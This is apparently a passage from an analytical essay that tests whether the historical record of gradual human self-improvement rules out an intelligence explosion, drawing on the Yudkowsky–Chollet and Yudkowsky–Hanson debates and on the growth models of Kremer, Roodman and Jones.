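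Naam is still right that the loop would not explode. But if difficulty rose only in proportion to the level of intelligence, every machine in the series would be twice as intelligent as its maker, without limit. The two series have the same feedback and differ only in how fast the work gets harder. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes a similar threshold for AI software. If the returns to research exceed it, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if they don't, each takes longer. Ord's paper for Forethought accordingly uses "recursive self-improvement" for loops that explode, loops that only speed up progress by some multiple, and loops that soon fizzle.

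The human record is a guide to machine progress only if whatever kept human progress gradual will also restrain machines. Chollet gave a reason to think it will when he wrote, "Our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". If that is true, replacing human researchers with faster or cleverer machines will change little, and the past is a good guide. But if human brains were the bottleneck, history only shows how a feedback loop behaves when its slowest part stays the same.

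## Whether human and machine self-improvement are the same kind of feedback

In his 2017 reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky called Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck "a startling assertion". He imagined turning AI researchers into software that ran a thousand times as fast as people. They could use computers but couldn't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI research would go only perhaps fifty times as fast, because the researchers would often have to wait for their computers. He thought that giving the human researchers of 2017 processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress fivefold at most. The fivefold estimate now looks low, since so much of AI's progress has come from using more computing power. But Chollet's claim holds only if the gain from faster researchers is close to zero, and it is hard to see why it would be.

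Someone who replies in this way can accept that civilization has improved itself gradually and still deny that machines would have to.

### Point by point

Yudkowsky said he was only testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

| Chollet's claim | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| No intelligence is general, and a human brain is specialised in being human. | People can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, so human intelligence is at least far more general. |
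| A mind needs a body, an upbringing and an environment. | It needs some experience, but gaining it might take three days instead of three decades. |
| People with very high IQs don't take over the world. | All human brains have the same design and nearly the same size. The cleverest chimpanzees build no rockets, but people do. |
| Only a whole civilization can build an AI better than a person, so that AI couldn't build a better one alone. | Human players developed Go together over many generations. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero overtook them after playing itself for three days. |
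| When one part of a system improves, other parts hold it back. | Intelligent agents look for ways round a bottleneck and often find them, so the world economy keeps growing. |
| The loop has been running for a long time, and better brains won't change it. | Some feedback loops run much faster than others. Hydrogen bombs already exist, but that doesn't make a supernova safe. |

Go is the best evidence in the table, because a machine quickly redid work that had taken many people a very long time. But a Go program can play millions of games entirely on a computer and use the rules to determine immediately who has won. A program that designs AI systems has to train a system before it can find out how good the design is.

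Chollet's argument about generality relied on a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with a rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next toss a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. Always predicting 73 percent does slightly better if the coin's true bias happens to be 73 percent, but Laplace's rule can adapt to any bias. If a sequence just repeats heads, tails, tails, a person can notice the pattern and predict every toss. All three methods would be useless in a world without patterns, but our world has them. Intelligence can therefore be more or less general without being universal, although this doesn't tell us how far it can exceed the human level.

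### A loop with a fixed brain in it

Yudkowsky (2013) explained the difference more fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Farming, science and computers each made later discoveries easier, but nobody could use them to grow a larger brain, speed up their neurons or improve how neurons learn. People with similarly wired brains of about 1,250 cubic centimetres produced all known technology.

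Evolution was too slow to change this. By Yudkowsky's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or about 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. A programmer can design a new mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how to forecast what happens when the brain changes too. Hanson recommended the "outside view", which means judging by how similar cases turned out, because people who reason about the details of their own case tend to be overconfident. Yudkowsky preferred an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. The Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, had held while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation, but when the bank began to accept inflation to reduce unemployment, people changed their expectations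 and the curve shifted. A trend in technology might shift in the same way if the inventors changed.

Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law kept the same slope even after computers had a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became cleverer. Yudkowsky thought this would be a remarkable coincidence. But Yudkowsky's alternative relied on quantities nobody had measured, such as "difficulty" and "knowledge", so Hanson distrusted it. Lucas's argument shows that an old trend may fail, but it can't be used to predict the trend that replaces it. Yudkowsky conceded that his own model made only vague, qualitative predictions.

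Some differences between people and machines multiply the pace of the loop once, while others can make its percentage growth rate keep rising. If the world economy grew fifty times as fast as its recent 3 percent a year, it would double in under six months instead of 23 years, but its growth would still be exponential. For the percentage rate to keep rising, improvements have to ease whatever limits the pace, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work.

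### Rewriting the improver

A program can in principle change the code it thinks with. Yudkowsky cares most about this difference from humans, because it lets the feedback loop improve the part that stays fixed in human self-improvement.

It isn't enough to produce an explosion, though, as he showed with an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Suppose the compiler makes itself 20 percent faster and uses the time it saves to look for further improvements. If each gain is a fifth of the previous one, it becomes 24 percent faster than the original, then 24.8 percent, and never gets beyond 25 percent. The compiler searches for improvements faster, but it doesn't get better at finding new kinds of improvement.

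In the 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote a more ambitious program, Eurisko, which used rules of thumb to solve problems and could revise those rules, including the rules for making revisions. It won a championship in a space-war game. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) counts it among the programs that came closest to open-ended learning, but it too eventually stopped improving. Eurisko could change more of itself than any person can, but it wasn't intelligent enough to find many useful changes.

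Sceptics can also treat people and their machines as a single improver, as Naam did with Intel, and reply that this improver has been changing for decades. For this reason, a commenter on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies, expected only limited further gains from removing people from the process entirely.

How much machines would speed up progress by replacing people depends on how much of the time people take up, which may be very different from their share of the work. If a new chip takes two years to develop, and waiting for human decisions accounts for 18 months of that, machines that decided instantly would cut the total to six months. If waiting accounts for only two months, they would cut the total to 22 months. Either gain would come only once unless the new chips, or the methods used to design them, also shortened the remaining steps.

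### Copies

Each person has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas developers can copy a trained program onto as many computers as they can afford. Solomonoff noted this advantage and also observed that machines could share knowledge more fully than people can through speech.

Yudkowsky's example of the limits of speech is a 1999 chess game in which world champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than any of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Thousands of brains couldn't combine their abilities well enough to beat one very good brain. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, which weakens the example considerably.

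*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who saw no reason to single out AI because "we already have billions of humans". This is a good reply to anyone who expects an explosion just from adding more human-like minds. Yudkowsky himself ranked the number of minds below their size and speed, and all three below the quality of their design. He thought science benefited surprisingly little from extra scientists. If that is because discoveries have to be made in sequence, extra copies of an AI will soon be of little use too, but they might do much better if the cause is bureaucracy and poor communication.

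Making a fixed number of copies enlarges the workforce only once, but copying contributes to acceleration if progress keeps making copies cheaper, as in Solomonoff's model.

### Speed

Neurons fire between about 2 and 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky inferred that physics would allow thought a million times as fast as ours. For a mind running at that speed, a year's thinking would take 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would pass in about 21 hours.

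A sceptic can answer that thinkers also need experiments. Yudkowsky agreed that this limits some fields, such as astronomy, where researchers have to wait for telescope time. But he observed that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that people are usually the scarcer resource. This supports a smaller speed-up than he needs, because a laboratory that is open eight hours a day can only triple its experiments by running 24 hours a day. After that, it needs more or faster equipment, which takes time to build.

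Yudkowsky suggested a way around this delay. If an AI could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone, it could order custom proteins from laboratories and use them to build molecular machines. He expected such machines to follow "very soon thereafter". In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of single proteins, but no such machines have followed. AlphaFold isn't the superintelligence Yudkowsky had in mind, but the case shows how much practical work can remain after a prediction problem is solved.

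By 2013 he doubted that faster hardware would be a major continuing cause of an explosion, and expected more from better algorithms. The first advanced AI might already need so much hardware that it would think slowly. Hall also separated speed from ability, asking whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. A thousandfold advantage in speed, like copying, multiplies the pace once, unless the machines use it to make themselves faster again.

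### Training time

A child needs about two decades to become a researcher, and Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later studied the brain, thought machines would face a similar delay. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes his argument that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, which take time, so machines designing machines would never produce an exponential rise in intelligence within a short period. It replies that many copies could gather experience worldwide at once and share it almost immediately.

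Copying removes the need to train every worker, but developers still have to train each new design before it can help with the next, so each generation takes some minimum time. If every generation takes at least three months and doubles the ability of the one before, ability rises at most sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but no faster than exponential. With a fixed minimum time, growth can be hyperbolic only if the gain from each generation keeps increasing. Even then, ability can't become infinite on a finite date unless a single generation makes an infinite gain.

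### Engelbart's tools for making tools

In the 1960s, the engineer Douglas Engelbart tried to speed up the feedback loop of human self-improvement. His paper *Augmenting Human Intellect* defined its subject as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in Nielsen 2015). He envisioned a way of life in which people combined their hunches and feel for a problem with better concepts, notation, methods and electronic aids. His team planned to use the tools it built to help build better ones. In 1968, the team showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first computer mouse they had seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email.

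Forty years later, Hanson used this history to test the idea of a runaway. He imagined a company called UberTool, which would keep using its own tools to improve them until it could more or less take over the world. He pointed out that Engelbart had come closer to such a plan than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart had understood very early that computer tools could help improve one another, and he had a skilled team and working systems. Hanson asked what odds people should have given Engelbart's team of taking over the world. MIRI (2013) published the exchange that followed as a book.

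Yudkowsky replied that the project was "insufficiently recursive". Engelbart could help people with the visible parts of intellectual work, such as cutting and pasting text, but not with the hidden work of finding good ideas. If he overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing went into struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20 percent would be only 2 percent. Yudkowsky wrote that the mouse might have started something much more dramatic if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

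His second reason was that a small team gets most of its technology from the rest of the world. If it creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its own work 50 percent more productive adds 0.5 percent to that progress. The team would do better to sell its tools than to keep them secret.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought office workers with modern tools were only 10 percent more productive than those of 1950, even at making better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as "recursive", when many earlier inventions had widened the range of things people could improve. Other readers thought the UberTool already existed as the internet and modern computing, which whole industries had built together.

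The case shows that good tools alone don't let a small group progress faster than the rest of the world. It is weaker evidence that unchanged brains were the obstacle, because the team's dependence on outside technology would have held it back anyway. An AI company that automated its own research would not be limited by unchanged human brains, but it would still be held back if it had to buy its chips and electricity from others.

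### Rising IQ scores

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many industrial countries during much of the twentieth century. The rise is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the psychologist who documented it in the 1980s. Test makers set the average at 100 and scale the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. At that rate of increase, someone with an average score in 1900 would score about 70 by the standards of 2000.

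The IQ gains were largest on abstract pattern puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic, so Flynn thought schooling and modern life had taught people to think in abstract categories. He didn't believe that people in 1900 had been so much less intelligent. Other researchers give more weight to better nutrition and less disease. In several rich countries, including Norway, scores later stopped rising or fell.

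If Flynn was right, the rise in IQ scores is another case of culture improving while the brain stays much the same, as Yudkowsky's account requires. If people did become much more intelligent, then the people making the improvements got smarter for several generations without an intelligence explosion. The American economy doesn't seem to have accelerated either. Yudkowsky cites the economist Tyler Cowen's claim that productivity growth, after allowing for labour and capital, fell from 0.75 percent a year before the 1970s to 0.25 percent afterwards.

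Even on the second reading, the comparison with AI is loose. A well-fed child gains little from more food, so such improvements run out. Each round of the loop also takes a generation, and nobody used the gains in intelligence to design better brains. Yudkowsky thought that a generation born with an average IQ of 140 would transform society, but he wouldn't have called even that an intelligence explosion.

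### From ape brains to human brains

People who expect an intelligence explosion cite the step from chimpanzee to human brains, as Yudkowsky did against Christiano, because a fourfold increase in size seems to have brought a huge gain in ability. Sceptics also cite it, because humans acquired language and began to accumulate knowledge too, which could explain most of the gain.

Yudkowsky thought most of the difference lay in how brains work rather than in their size, since evolution can enlarge an organ fairly quickly. His argument was about how hard progress had been. In his rough timeline, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. If the second step had been ten times as hard as the first, it would have taken 32 million years at the same pace. He admitted that these species aren't evenly spaced steps in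 intelligence, but he saw no sign of steeply diminishing returns in tools, campfires or brain size either.

Yudkowsky found another clue in the growth of human brains. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When its methods became more efficient, a smaller brain could have done the same thinking with less energy. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have helped survival and reproduction enough to justify the energy it used. In a later summary, he warned against treating this growth as a direct measure of how intelligence rises with brain size. Christiano's point that natural selection didn't favour scientific ability also applies here.

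The strongest alternative explanation, which Yudkowsky himself raised, is that humans made a one-time gain. Once people can pass on what they know, every generation can build on the last, and no species can make that change twice. Yudkowsky replied that people may have made only a small part of the possible gain, since they can't copy skills directly from one brain to another. But going from no sharing to a little may be worth more than going from a little to perfect sharing. A critic in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* made a related point about apes. A chimpanzee's brain was already highly developed and lacked mainly the ability to handle symbols, so adding that ability had an enormous effect. Computers have always been good with symbols, so they have no such gap to fill.

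According to Hall, Neanderthals' brains were about 10 percent larger than ours, but their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years, so brain size alone wasn't enough to produce technological progress. Hall inferred that modern humans had some more general ability to learn. But he acknowledged that nobody knew whether Neanderthals had language, so their slow progress fits the sceptics' explanation too.

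Suppose Yudkowsky is right about the returns. Natural selection improved brains, and early humans didn't design the next generation of brains. A self-improving AI would do its own design work, and do more of it as it improved. The table shows the effect of this under three possible relationships between ability and total effort so far. Ability and total effort both start at 1, and constant effort means one unit a year.

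| Ability rises with | Constant effort: years to levels 10 and 100 | Effort equal to ability: years to levels 10 and 100 | Growth in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of total effort | 99 and 9,999 | 18 and 198 | Linear |
| Total effort | 9 and 99 | 2.3 and 4.6 | Exponential |
| The square of total effort | 2.2 and 9 | 0.7 and 0.9 | Hyperbolic |

Yudkowsky read the fossil record as showing returns in proportion to effort or somewhat better. He accepted that brains may have seemed to improve faster over time only because selection for intelligence became stronger. In that case the middle row fits, and a machine that takes over the design work would grow exponentially, perhaps very fast, with a constant doubling time. The doubling time would keep shrinking only if returns were better than proportional, and the fossil record isn't enough to show that they are. Yudkowsky also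 wrote that the difficulty of improving minds is almost certainly different for evolution, for human engineers and for AI, so the growth exponent for AI research has to come from evidence about research.

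## Whether economic history already contains faster-than-exponential growth

The human population has not followed a single exponential curve, although the historical objection assumes that civilization has improved itself without exploding, and Chollet thought its progress had been merely linear. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, uses estimates that put the population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC. At 1 percent a year, 4 million people become 8 billion in less than 800 years, but the increase took 12,000. The growth rate must have been far lower for most of that time and risen later.

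Christiano made the same point in his comment on Felten's post at CITP, citing the rise in population growth from about 0.001 to 1 percent a year. He expected growth to slow eventually, but asked whether there was still room for it to reach 10 or 100 percent a year first. He thought most people would call such a rise a singularity.

A rising growth rate could come from one feedback loop that ran throughout history, or from a few separate revolutions.

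### More people, more ideas

Kremer's model is a feedback loop between people and ideas.

1. The amount of land is fixed, so technology determines how many people can live on it. When income rises above subsistence, the population grows until income falls back. If land accounts for a third of the value of output, technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people.
2. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same whether ten people or ten million use it. Twice as many people therefore improve everyone's technology twice as fast.
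3. Population growth follows technology, so its percentage rate is proportional to the number of people alive.

As an equation, this is:

growth of population per year = constant × population²

With a growth exponent of 2, the population growth rate is proportional to population, so growth is hyperbolic. Kremer tested this prediction on 37 periods between 1 million BC and 1990. In the best fit, the growth rate rises by 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people, and population accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates.

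| Start of period | Population (millions) | Estimated growth per year | Growth at 0.52 points per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

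The 92 percent figure overstates how well the rule fits. It is based on errors measured in percentage points, and early growth rates were so small compared with modern ones that even large relative errors in the early periods hardly affect it. For example, around 4000 BC, as farming spread, the population grew nearly twenty times as fast as the rule implies. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the figure fell to 62 percent.

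If the rule had continued to hold after 1960, the population would have become infinite in about 2023. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had published a similar equation in 1960 that put the date at Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumed they were joking. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

Kremer's other test used places that had lost contact with one another. When the ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced fastest. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, where people had even lost the ability to make bone tools. The regions rank in the same order by land area, and the chance of that match at random is 1 in 24.

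This is good evidence that isolation and small populations hold technology back, but four regions are a small sample, and a large continent also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The exact equation was less accurate than the predicted ranking. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate of the real figure.

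### Three periods of exponential growth

The misfit around 4000 BC looks less like noise in light of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998), which divides the last two million years into periods of foraging, farming and industry. The world economy grew exponentially within each period, expanding by a factor of a few hundred, and grew roughly a hundred times as fast in each as in the one before.

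Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* gives Hanson's more exact figures, in which the growth rate rose 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Since the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, the farming economy must have doubled about every 900 years and the foraging economy about every 225,000 years.

In this account, a new way of living starts out too small to affect the total, then outgrows everything else. Suppose an old sector doubles every 900 years and a new one every 15. The new sector goes from a tenth of the economy to nine-tenths in about 97 years, while total growth rises from 0.5 to 4.3 percent a year. The whole economy accelerates even though each sector grows at a constant rate. Hanson found the change to industry smoother than the change to farming, because industry complemented farming, whereas farming replaced hunting.

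Kremer's population figures give a rough idea of how long the two transitions lasted. Growth took about six thousand years to rise from 0.003 percent a year before 10,000 BC to 0.07 percent around 4000 BC, and about 450 years to rise from 0.25 percent in the sixteenth century to 2 percent in the 1960s. Each transition was therefore shorter than a single doubling in the period before it. If the next transition follows the same pattern, it will take less than 15 years.

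Hanson's own forecast is faster. He expected that if the next transition was as gradual as the industrial one, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. Eventually it would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks, so his range is somewhat too fast even on his own assumption.

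Hanson's estimates have also varied a great deal. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) expected the next period to begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of his paper "weakly" suggests a doubling time of days. According to the Foresight Institute's essay, the second jump was about a quarter of the size of the first. If the third shrinks by the same ratio, the economy will double about once a year. Two past jumps are too little evidence for choosing between these forecasts.

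Growth in Hanson's history is faster than exponential overall, even though each period is exponential. If every period lasted eight doublings and grew a hundred times as fast as the one before, the industrial period would take 120 years, the next 1.2 years and the one after that about four days. Infinitely many periods would fit into a little over 121 years, so growth that speeds up in jumps rather than along a smooth curve can still lead to a mathematical singularity.

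### A date for infinite output

Kremer studied population because estimates of world output before modern times were so poor. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a similar equation to output itself, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019:

growth rate of output = constant × output^B, plus random shocks

If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if it is above 0, growth is hyperbolic. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, which makes the growth exponent 1.55, so each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a curve and treated shocks as measurement error. Roodman let every shock affect later growth, so that a plague could delay an invention by centuries. This allowed him to estimate a range of dates for when output becomes infinite. The median is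 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. The date his model gives for it shows how strongly the past pattern points towards acceleration. If the data go back a million years, the date moves to 2041 or 2060, depending on how many recent observations the fit includes. Cutting the earliest output figures by almost two-thirds, and later ones by less, moves it only to 2050.

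Recent decades matter more. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's model predicts infinite output in 2031 instead of 2047, so 19 more years of data pushed the date back by 16 years. On a smooth path to infinity in 2047, output would have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but it had only doubled since 2000, which is 3.7 percent a year. Output was above the middle of the model's predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and it has fallen further down that range in each decade since 1960. Random departures from a smooth curve wouldn't form such long runs. Roodman accepted that growth may speed up in episodes.

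### What the early data can show

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel writes that, as far as he can tell, Kremer's estimates for the years from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The best of the newer archaeological evidence he examined fits hyperbolic growth slightly poorly. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth would explain the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth does.

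He also doubted that invention mattered as much as Kremer's model requires, because farming economies grew largely as people cleared land, acquired more draught animals and spread existing crops to new places.

In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano argued that even rough figures show some acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. If the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, but Kremer's figures show the population growing only about 43-fold in that time. Christiano conceded that the result depends on the figures for the first 1,500 years AD. If the economy only doubled in that period, the same pace would imply a hundredfold increase over the 10,000 years before it, which is much more believable.

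Garfinkel fitted the population figures up to 1700 and estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes exponential growth (B = 0) and rules out Kremer's value of 1. Roodman objected that 1 was the wrong value to test, because any B above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date. He is right, so the pre-industrial data can't settle the question, since the range runs from slowing growth to growth nearly as explosive as Roodman's.

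They also disagreed about what could cause a jump. Garfinkel listed many differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy sources, schooling, finance and organised research. Christiano answered that a long list makes a jump less likely, because so many separate things would have to change at once. Garfinkel thought the changes might be connected. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal then made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines. The two ended up fairly close, and Garfinkel considered a noisy hyperbola and a few transitions about equally plausible. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, from a series that relies on the accelerating pattern, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit to that pattern.

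Newer work on productivity suggests that growth sped up in jumps, at least in recent centuries. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. This pattern holds across countries and periods. If productivity starts at 1 and gains 0.02 a year, it grows by 2 percent in the first year but by only 1 percent a year once it reaches 2. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) looks further back and finds that the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between those dates, productivity grew more slowly than an exponential curve. World output could still accelerate, because it also depends on how many workers and machines there are.

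If there was only one great acceleration, the Singularity may already be over. The economist Brad DeLong took this view in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), where he identified the Singularity with the long nineteenth century and doubted that such profound change would ever happen so quickly again.

### Why the acceleration stopped

World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1 percent by 2019. According to Roodman, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. The Slate Star Codex blog post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* credits most of its good ideas to Christiano.

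In Kremer's fuller model, this had to happen at some point. For most of history, extra births used up the gains from better technology, so income per person hardly rose. But invention sped up as the population grew, and there is a limit to how fast people can have children. Once technology improved faster than the population could grow, people became richer. Rising incomes at first lead families to have more surviving children, but at higher incomes families have fewer, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable and children need more schooling. New ideas then still raised incomes, but they no longer added much to the number of people who could come up with more ideas.

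Falling birth rates can't be the whole explanation. The population still rose from 3 billion in 1960 to more than 8 billion. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, technology should now be improving almost three times as fast as it was then, but it isn't. Kremer therefore also considered a version by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology grows at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

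US economic growth also fits poorly with the population explanation. Income per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, although population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year to 0.7 percent. Roodman considers this steadiness harder to explain than acceleration. Standard growth models produce a constant rate only because economists assume that something outside the model, usually population or technology, grows at a constant rate.

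### Workers that money can buy

Kremer's loop weakened when extra output stopped turning into extra people. AI could restore it if companies can spend the extra output on computers that do the work of researchers.

The economic argument depends on which inputs can grow along with output. In the usual model, doubling workers and machines doubles output, and if technology also improves, output more than doubles. A richer economy can readily buy more machines and research equipment, but not a larger human population. Once AI can replace workers, an economy can build more of every important input except natural resources. Roodman shows that when output feeds back into all the inputs, steady growth almost never happens, and the economy tends either to shrink or to explode. He names AI as the most plausible cause of a great increase in output.

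Solomonoff's 1985 model already had this structure, with the research workforce growing through purchases of machines instead of births. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord describes a shortcut. AI labour equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so if a company's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers and those researchers make the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run 20,000. This adds researchers without raising children or building factories. Sandberg likewise concluded from his review of growth models that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once minds can be copied.

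The new loop could also run much faster than the old one. World population has always taken at least about 35 years to double, but the number of AI researchers can double as fast as companies can obtain chips or improve software.

This restores the link only if AI can do the whole of a researcher's job. If every discovery still needs a fixed amount of human work, the number of people will still limit progress. Running out of natural resources could also end the process. In one of Roodman's simulations, economic activity uses up resources faster than they recover, and output shoots up and then collapses to zero.

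### What remains of the objection

By Hanson's figures, the world economy now grows about 15,000 times as fast as it did when everyone foraged. A forager might well call that an explosion. So the premise that civilization has never exploded is true only on a short timescale, or if "explosion" means something faster than the change from foraging to industry. Sceptics also can't use history to show that self-improvement brings only steady progress, because feedback between people and ideas may have made growth accelerate.

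The same history gives little support for expecting an explosion within months. The change to farming took thousands of years, and the change to industry took centuries. Hanson's figure of weeks depends on assuming that a pattern with two examples will continue. A forecast of months has to be based on how quickly machines can complete the feedback loop, and on whether research gets harder faster than they improve. Sceptics also have a better argument than claiming that nothing ever accelerated, because the loop between people and ideas had perhaps been speeding up for ten thousand years and still weakened within a few decades of the twentieth century, when families chose to have fewer children.

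## Whether research gets harder faster than researchers improve

When AI systems do the research on their own software, each improvement gives the developer more or better researchers, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next one takes more work. If a doubling of ability more than makes up for the extra work, the next doubling comes sooner and progress accelerates. Otherwise, each doubling takes longer than the last and the feedback fades. Kurzweil and Chollet could only guess which effect was stronger. Economists have since tried to measure both, but only in research done by people.

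### Jones's equation

Several recent models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = constant × (research labour)^λ × level^(1 − β)

λ (lambda) stands for crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if λ is 0.6, they progress only about 1.5 times as fast. β (beta) stands for ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, the same researchers would make the same percentage gain every year. If it is 0.5, their percentage gain halves each time the level quadruples.

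With a fixed number of researchers, any β above 0 makes growth slower than exponential, so steady growth requires ever more of them.

AI changes the labour term. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord takes "level" to mean the efficiency of AI software. On a fixed stock of chips, AI labour rises in proportion to that efficiency, so the equation becomes:

rate of improvement = constant × level^(1 + λ − β)

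The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Ord uses r for the exponent p, which is a different quantity from the r defined here, although both have their threshold at 1.

In these two cases, the first doubling takes six months and λ is 0.6.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent (p) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
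| Returns to research (r) | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 93% | 115% |
| Level after 1 year | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Level after 5 years | about 65,000 | about 95 |
| Level reaches infinity | after about 7.5 years | never |

After a year, the two cases are so close that measurement error could hide the difference, but after five years they differ by a factor of nearly 700.

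The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but crowding also affects how quickly it does. Without crowding (λ = 1), and with r still at 1.2, the level reaches infinity after about 4.6 years instead of 7.5.

### Why harder research can still accelerate

Thorstad's main evidence in *Against the singularity hypothesis* is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the fish near the surface first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

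Thorstad's example closest to AI comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chip makers kept Moore's law going only by putting far more labour and money into research. Thorstad adds that machines will face the same problem, since any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first.

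These figures are good evidence that β is above 0, but an explosion doesn't require β to be 0. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. So even in the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find, each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity, which puts r at about 5, far above the threshold.

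This doesn't show that chips could have caused an explosion, because better chips didn't replace the engineers, and an engineer who could think a million times faster would still have had to wait for a factory. But growth in the number or ability of researchers also compounds, which Thorstad leaves out when he argues that even a slow decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds. If the workforce had grown a millionfold, an eighteenfold decline in productivity would matter little.

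### Estimates for AI software

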